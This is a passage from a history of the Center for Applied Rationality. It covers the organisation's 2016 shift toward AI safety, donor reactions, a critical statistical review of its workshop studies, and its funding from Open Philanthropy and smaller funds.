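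Several people who thought AI safety important had told Salamon that its importance was why CFAR should stay neutral, so that it could attract people whom an AI label would make wary. She in effect accepted that some of them might stay away, replying that CFAR had a view about AI and would not hide it to attract participants. In Zolayvar's discussion on Arbital, Timothy Chu was more relaxed. He thought the experiment worth trying because, if AI safety damaged CFAR's reputation, the same people could start a programme under another name.

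The mission statement was meant to make CFAR easier to understand, but commenters under Salamon's link criticized its wording. One of them, owencb, called it "extremely jargon-heavy" and listed phrases such as "original seeing", "thinker/doer" and "know the right passwords". Links to explanations still left the reader with too much work. Another, jsteinhardt, pointed out that "existential risk" and "AI safety" were not defined, and Salamon agreed to add links. She did not respond to the broader complaint about jargon, or to a reader who asked what evidence showed that CFAR's trainees were better placed to help the world than other people of similar intelligence.

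### The case for the change

Supporters thought CFAR had gone long enough without specialising. The commenter Academian said it had already created a great deal of value as a general organisation and should now trade some of its breadth for a more direct effect on existential risk. Others said the problem was urgent, arguing that if AI might threaten everyone's survival, AI safety deserved attention even though nobody could measure progress well.

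A less obvious argument was that an open commitment to AI safety would help participants coordinate. When everyone in a group is committed to AI safety and knows that the others are too, each can make plans that depend on the others' plans. If CFAR advertised itself as neutral, participants could not safely assume this shared commitment, and the group would be less able to act together. Counting seminars would not measure this benefit. CFAR's willingness to give up neutrality might also persuade outsiders to take the cause more seriously.

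Supporters could also point to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had attended CFAR workshops before helping to found it. Elon Musk and leading AI researchers attended the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, and Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. Volunteers inspired by CFAR had helped with the work. This is decent evidence that CFAR mattered to AI safety, although the account comes from CFAR's supporters and nobody knows what Tegmark and Tallinn would have done without CFAR. But it happened while CFAR still presented itself as broadly neutral, so it does little to show that neutrality was holding CFAR back.

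Some thought that little had changed and that the 2016 announcement only refined an existing aim. One LessWrong commenter remembered CFAR explaining at a 2014 effective altruism conference that it looked for rational, altruistic and capable people, hoping that they would pick up these qualities from one another and help solve the world's big problems. The commenter had first written that CFAR said this every year, but then realised that they had only one distinct memory of it. They thought that CFAR might not have publicised the aim well.

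Salamon's account only partly fits this. She wrote that Valentine Smith and Julia Galef had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation, and that she had "goofed this up" with them. She attributed this to poor planning rather than deception. CFAR may always have wanted to help with important problems, but two of its four founders had evidently expected it not to settle on one. Several readers who disliked the new focus, and some who liked it, were glad that CFAR was now open about it.

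### What donors did

The posts did not ask for money, but they were directly relevant to that winter's appeal. One reader who planned to give to MIRI asked whether the coming explanations might persuade them to choose CFAR instead. Salamon replied under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that the explanations should all be up by about 18 December, and offered to discuss by Skype or email what a donation to CFAR would do. She thought both charities "very good buys" and hoped each would get some money, but expected the case for MIRI to be more straightforward. By adopting MIRI's cause, CFAR had invited donors to compare the two charities before it had finished making its own case.

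The lawyer expected to stop making modest annual donations. Another donor said they had already stopped and would not give CFAR "even 1 cent" more. This donor had limited their gifts for years because they doubted CFAR's neutrality, and they offered to give more to a truly neutral institute. A third donor liked the change and intended to keep giving. Nobody in these discussions announced a larger gift because of the change.

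The totals show no widespread loss of donors. The appeal beat its first target, and the next one raised nearly twice as much. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, whose purpose matched CFAR's new focus, funded the down payment on the venue. The refocus may therefore have attracted more money than it lost, but in 2017–18 CFAR was also offering donors a larger plan and a building, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the change of mission.

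### What became of CFAR's neutrality

Salamon suggested Convergence to people who wanted a project with no position on AI. Galef was about to launch this small organisation under CFAR's auspices. It would arrange "double crux" conversations between effective altruists and people in fields such as technology and academia. In a double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim that would change either person's mind if they turned out to be wrong about it. owencb liked the idea but thought it too specialised to replace a general rationality organisation.

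CFAR's largest new commitment was to AI. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which it ran with MIRI from 2018, took about a third of its staff's time. Answering readers' questions in late 2019, Salamon suggested that CFAR might be called a "Center for bridging between common sense and singularity scenarios" (futures in which AI transforms the world). The AI workshops fit that description because they let CFAR see what happened when people first took AI risk seriously, and they gave CFAR a chance to use its ideas.

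CFAR still did general work. Main workshops, alumni reunions and alumni workshops unrelated to AI made up about 30 percent of the days its staff spent at workshops in the two years to late 2019. The lawyer's fear that CFAR would work only with AI researchers did not come true, though CFAR did shift a long way towards AI. By then, effective altruists were often asking Salamon why CFAR didn't run only AI safety workshops.

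It is less clear whether the AI label put people off. CFAR's programme income rose by about a fifth in 2017, which suggests that paying participants did not disappear at once. It fell by more than half in 2018, but CFAR had planned to replace some paid workshops with free ones, so the fall is weak evidence of lower demand. The figures also exclude anyone who decided not to apply because of the label.

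The prediction about stunted methods may be impossible to check. One reader imagined two CFARs that started with the same team, one devoted to general rationality and the other to AI safety. After two years apart, each would write a curriculum for the other, and a comparison would show whether specialisation had narrowed the research. Only one CFAR existed, so nobody could compare it with a neutral version to see which techniques it had missed.

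CFAR no longer describes itself as it did in December 2016. In 2026 its *Mission* page mentions AI once, between bioengineered weapons and climate change, as an example of a problem that human intelligence will create. Some of that wording probably dates from 2018, since it compares what one person could do in 1018, 1918 and 2008, which are 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2018. If so, CFAR was already describing its purpose in general terms in the year it began the computer scientists' workshops. The page now says CFAR wants to provide a place where "rationality geeks" can compare notes on how their minds work. They were one of the three groups Salamon named in 2016, and the page doesn't mention the other two, AI researchers and effective altruists.

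## The evidence offered to donors and the judgement of large funders

Most of the evidence CFAR offered donors in December 2013 came from people who had enjoyed its workshops. When asked whether they were glad they had come, participants gave an average answer of 9.3 out of 10. But people can be glad they spent four days in interesting company without reasoning any better afterwards. CFAR also had the results of one small experiment, and it told donors that it was still unclear whether workshops helped those who attended.

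### The randomised admission of 2012

In the summer of 2012 CFAR randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants to an early workshop and kept the other 17 as a control group. Both groups answered surveys beforehand and again about a year later, and their friends answered surveys about them. People who seek out a reasoning workshop may be about to improve their lives anyway, but random admission should make this equally true of both groups.

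A year later, CFAR found no increase in income, happiness or exercise. It did find gains in emotional stability (p = .002) and in self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve problems by working at them (p = .007). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the workshop had no effect. CFAR found no effect on a much larger number of measures.

With groups of 15 and 17, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/15 + 1/17), or about 0.35 standard deviations. An effect must be about 2.8 times that size, or one standard deviation, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual 5 percent threshold. That would lift the average participant above 84 percent of the control group. If the workshops had raised happiness by a quarter of a standard deviation, the trial would have had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Comparing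 each person's change over the year, rather than the final scores, would improve these odds somewhat. CFAR called the missing gains "non-negligible evidence of absence", which is fair for enormous effects but not for modest ones.

The small sample also casts doubt on the two positive results. In a plain comparison of final scores, a difference had to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant effect was probably overestimated. CFAR also measured many outcomes, which made false positives more likely, and it did not tell donors how many. If there were 20 independent outcomes and the workshop did nothing, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 64 percent. The chance would be 13 percent for a p-value of .007 or lower, and 4 percent for .002 or lower. A common correction divides the .05 threshold by the number of outcomes, giving .0025 for 20. Emotional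 stability, at .002, would still be significant, but self-efficacy, at .007, would not. The emotional stability result was worth testing in a second study, but it gave donors little reason to contribute.

Peter Hurford (now Wildeford) asked what result would change CFAR's plans, and Salamon replied that the trial was exploratory. An exploratory trial was a reasonable use of 32 people, since a small trial can suggest what a larger one should measure, but it could do little to test whether CFAR was worth funding.

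In January 2015, during the matching drive, a reader quoted a claim on CFAR's website that it was "breaking new ground" by studying the long-term effects of rationality training in randomised controlled trials. The reader pointed out that CFAR had published no papers on these trials and advised people not to donate until it did. Salamon agreed that the page was out of date, that this reflected badly on CFAR, and that "we should not make that claim at this time". CFAR had run only the 2012 trial and a small online experiment. It had judged its 2014 workshops by staff impressions and by what it called crude surveys of what people felt they had learnt.

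In 2013 CFAR promised to post the trial's details on its blog soon. Two years later it still hadn't, and a member of the control group complained that this made them trust CFAR's newer research less. Dan Keys, who ran the research, said that the trial had been too small to be informative and that not publishing it had been a mistake.

Salamon expected to run another randomised trial in 2015, but a convincing one would have been hard to arrange. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 175 people in each group. At 25 people a workshop, the treatment group would fill seven workshops, which is as many people as attended in all of 2013. The control group would need another 175 people who wanted to attend and agreed to wait a year.

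### The alumni study of 2015

CFAR chose a larger study without a control group. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared what participants said about themselves shortly before a workshop and about a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. They had attended between February 2014 and April 2015, and their average age was about 27.

Keys reported each change as an effect size, d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the first survey's scores. At d = 0.3, the average person moves from the middle of the original group to its 62nd percentile. The table shows selected results.

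| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
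| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Keys listed 24 measures, of which 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one, so it is a poor explanation for these results. It is harder to rule out other causes that could have moved so many answers in the same direction.

Participants might have improved without the workshop. Keys argued that happiness and emotional stability do not normally rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. The time between the two surveys varied from 190 to 564 days. People who waited longer should have improved more if they were improving steadily for other reasons, but they had not, which makes steady improvement an unlikely explanation for most of the gains. This argument is weaker for satisfaction with romantic life, which rose mainly because the share of participants in a relationship went from 58 to 67 percent,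 and many people in their mid-twenties find a partner without attending a workshop.

The study is less able to rule out the possibility that people sign up when life is going badly and then recover anyway. Keys polled CFAR's staff on whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. The five who answered gave an average of 0.4 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high), and all stressed that they were guessing. Many participants had signed up months ahead, which gave them time to recover before the first survey, but only a control group could have ruled out this explanation.

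Missing answers seem a smaller problem. If everyone who skipped the second survey had not changed, the effects would shrink to 69 percent of the reported size, and the effect on conscientiousness would fall from 0.24 to about 0.17. CFAR followed up with people from the two latest workshops until 88 percent had answered, and their average improvement matched that of the whole sample.

Nearly all the gains were self-reported. The two largest were on questions CFAR had written about things its workshops taught. Keys advised readers to give these two results less weight, because someone who has learnt that planning for obstacles is a good habit may report doing it more even if they don't. CFAR was also surveying participants' friends, which would have helped check the self-reports, but it published the study before those answers were ready.

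One of the few tests of actual reasoning was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Of those who saw the puzzle before the workshop, 34 percent got it right, compared with 43 percent of those who saw it only afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. On three other tests of bias, Keys could not detect the bias in the sample even before the workshop, so there was no measured bias for the workshop to reduce.

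The study therefore gives moderate evidence that CFAR's alumni became somewhat happier, more organised and more confident, and weaker evidence that the workshops caused these changes. It gives almost no evidence that they formed more accurate beliefs, the part of CFAR's mission that set it apart from other self-improvement courses. Keys acknowledged that the study did not focus on participants' beliefs or impact on the world.

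The 2015 study again found the two gains from 2012, in self-efficacy and emotional stability, and Keys presented this as a replication. With groups as small as those of 2012, a simple comparison of the two would need a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations to produce a p-value of .002. The 2015 figure for emotional stability was 0.13. Any real effect is probably far smaller than the 2012 trial suggested, and the 2015 study had no control group, so it could not confirm that the workshops caused it.

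*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a LessWrong post, still cites the study as evidence for the workshops and compares its figure for work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3. The comparison favours CFAR because the antidepressant figure is the drug's advantage over a placebo, whereas CFAR's is the entire change over a year, including any that would have happened without the workshop.

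### Counting careers

By 2017 CFAR was offering donors a different kind of evidence, about its alumni's work. In January it published *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017), which described people at MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital. CFAR asked them to guess what they would have done without it.

Some of the guesses were modest. Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, thought CFAR's existence had raised the chance of his working at MIRI from about 30 percent to 60 percent, but added that he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions. Jessica Taylor, who led one of MIRI's two research programmes, thought she would probably have joined without CFAR, and put the chance that she wouldn't have at 10 to 50 percent. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, attributed 5 to 10 percent of MIRI's research output to the skills his staff had gained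 from CFAR.

The best-known case was the Future of Life Institute. Four of its five founders were CFAR alumni, including Max Tegmark, who wrote that "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". Salamon had already quoted this statement in the January 2015 appeal. Tegmark said that seeing so many talented, idealistic people had given him confidence that the project could succeed. Another founder, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that without the rationality community the institute probably wouldn't have taken the form it did, though some of the founders would most likely have started something against existential risk. Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and the one founder who was not an alumnus had organised a conference together in 2011, which supports her guess. CFAR seems to have helped, but donors could not credit it with everything the institute achieved.

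CFAR picked these cases because they had turned out well. The *CFAR 2017 Impact Report*, published with that December's appeal, attempted a more systematic count. CFAR (2017) surveyed its alumni and looked for people with an "increase in expected impact". To qualify, a person had to be on a high-impact path that was substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant role in the change. Staff judged that 159 of 894 alumni qualified.

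The 159 included 15 people who had worked or collaborated with MIRI, 19 at other organisations in effective altruism or AI, and 28 who had taken steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job or record in it yet. Another 32 were donors, who qualified by giving at least an extra $5,000 to effective charities. CFAR also counted 13 people who had gone on to work with CFAR or its summer programmes for teenagers. Counting them is somewhat circular, since their value depends on whether those programmes do any good.

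About half the alumni did not answer the survey, so 159 may well undercount those who would have met the criteria. But the criteria relied on people's own accounts of why their lives had changed. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a LessWrong post, objected that respondents had to look back over several years and compose a story about what the workshop had done. A personality questionnaire at least asks how things are now. The post also suggested Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of pattern puzzles, because it measures performance. Keys replied that a person could become a far better problem-solver with little change in that score. He said CFAR was still collecting the measures from its 2015 study, but they were too noisy to compare workshops and arrived too late to help improve classes.

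CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22. It dropped five because CFAR didn't seem to have affected their paths much. Interviewers asked what the "counterfactual you" would be doing, so that polite alumni could answer "valuable things" without slighting CFAR. Staff concluded that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as a new hire brings to an effective altruism organisation. CFAR kept the profiles private because they contained personal details, and acknowledged that outsiders could not easily check its judgement.

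CFAR spent about $3.7 million from 2013 to 2016, or roughly $280,000 for each of those 13 people. This figure is crude because it leaves out any effect on other alumni, and some of the 13 may have changed because of a 2017 programme. Still, a donor had to believe either that one such change was worth a few hundred thousand dollars or that the effects on other alumni made up the difference.

The report also contained the best evidence supporting CFAR's turn to AI. Per participant, programmes focused on AI increased impact about 3.3 times as much as main workshops did, the average of two estimates, 3.7 and 2.9. The comparison is unfair to the main workshops, because CFAR chose already promising people for the AI programmes. All 12 profiled alumni who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. CFAR may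 still have sped them up or steadied them.

### Comparisons with other charities

Even a donor who believed all of this had to consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere. In January 2015 a reader asked why a gift to CFAR would do anywhere near as much good as one to MIRI or GiveWell. Salamon answered that thinking skill had been one of the biggest causes of progress in history and would matter even more if humanity faced unusually tricky threats to its survival. She said CFAR seemed well placed to make some headway.

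Many people would accept this argument for the importance of better thinking, but it doesn't establish how much thinking improves per dollar given to CFAR. CFAR had very little evidence on that question, whereas GiveWell could offer donors an estimated cost per life saved.

The undergraduate who gave $180 that month tried to compare the two directly. They took CFAR's funding gap to be about $400,000 a year and the cost of saving a life through a good charity to be $5,000, so funding CFAR for a year cost as much as saving 80 lives. They were unsure that CFAR would do that much good in one year, but felt certain that a decade of its work would save more than 800 lives. A decade also costs ten times as much, so the second answer can differ from the first only if CFAR's benefits grow or arrive late. That may be true of an organisation developing a new curriculum, but the undergraduate assumed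 it without showing it.

They also argued that if they didn't fund a malaria charity, other effective altruists would, whereas CFAR might find nobody to replace them. That argument was stronger in early 2015 than 18 months later, when CFAR gained a donor much larger than all its others.

### Open Philanthropy

In July 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to CFAR of $1,035,000 over two years. If donors had exactly filled the matches of 2013–14 and 2014–15, CFAR's three winter appeals from 2012–13 to 2014–15 would have raised a total of about $706,000, including matching money. That total excludes the poor appeal of 2015–16, which raised an unknown amount.

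Open Philanthropy considered CFAR's management and operations below the standard it normally expected, and had seen only limited improvement in two years. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals, believed CFAR had already drawn talented people into work on AI risk, and thought lack of money was part of the reason CFAR was badly run. About 70 percent of the grant, $720,000, was for organisational improvements such as better pay, an executive assistant and outside accountants. Another $100,000 was for workshop scholarships and $120,000 for a European version of SPARC.

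Open Philanthropy's evidence was much the same as what CFAR gave the public. It cited the Future of Life Institute, the researchers MIRI had recruited through the summer fellows programme, and the founder of Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad, who called CFAR influential in Wave's success. None of these is a controlled comparison. Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning.

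One of the three examples soon became much weaker evidence. After deciding on the grant, Open Philanthropy finished an evaluation of MIRI and substantially lowered its estimate of the value of recruiting for it, though the new estimate was still uncertain. The same doubt applies to CFAR's case studies and its count of 159, because the value of a career change depends on the value of the work it leads to. Donors who doubted the value of MIRI's research therefore had reason to discount CFAR's results.

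The grant probably shaped the evidence that ordinary donors saw later. CFAR had agreed to devise measures of its impact within six months and publish them within a year, and Open Philanthropy particularly wanted to see significant changes of plan among alumni. The case studies came out six months after the grant, and the impact report came out after 17 months, about five months late. CFAR had begun its impact survey in May 2016, before the award, so it had its own interest in careers.

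In January 2018, a month after the impact report, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of $1 million over two years. It said CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement and that it would now judge the grant mainly on whether CFAR gave adequate evidence of better careers.

Two years later, in early 2020, Open Philanthropy made its last grant to CFAR, a $375,000 "exit grant" that it said would provide about a year of operating support. At the rate CFAR planned to spend in 2020, the money would have covered a little over three months of its whole budget. Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for ending its support. It may have found the evidence on careers inadequate or preferred other ways to spend the money.

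### The smaller funds, and what the public gave

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of four funds through which effective altruists pool their donations, gave CFAR $150,000 in April 2019. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Oliver Habryka, who led the fund's investigation, meant the grant to cover the next few months of the funding gap left when CFAR held no winter fundraiser. In August the fund recommended another $150,000, which an anonymous donor paid instead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CFAR $110,000 that month and $150,000 in November.

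| Date | Funder | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, over two years |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | Over two years, including $120,000 for the European programme |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | European summer programme |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support over two years |
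| 2018 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | About $1.1 million | Including $800,000 for the venue |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | To avoid major cuts |
| August 2019 | Anonymous donor | $150,000 | Recommended by the Long-Term Future Fund |
| August 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $110,000 | First grant round |
| November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150,000 | Last round of the year |
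| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | Exit grant |

Open Philanthropy's grants of 2016 and 2018, excluding money for teenagers' programmes, came to about $1.9 million over four years. The public gave about $1.4 million over the four winters from 2016–17 to 2019–20, one of which had no appeal. The 2017–18 appeal was the only one to raise more than the roughly $500,000 that Open Philanthropy was providing each year. The four grants of 2019 alone came to $560,000, about two and a half times what the appeal at the end of that year raised.

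By 2019, CFAR depended on the decisions of a few large funders. Grants supplied most of its income that year, and it told donors that it was looking for new funders to avoid major cutbacks. It planned to ask the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $225,000 a year, which would have replaced less than half of what Open Philanthropy had been giving.
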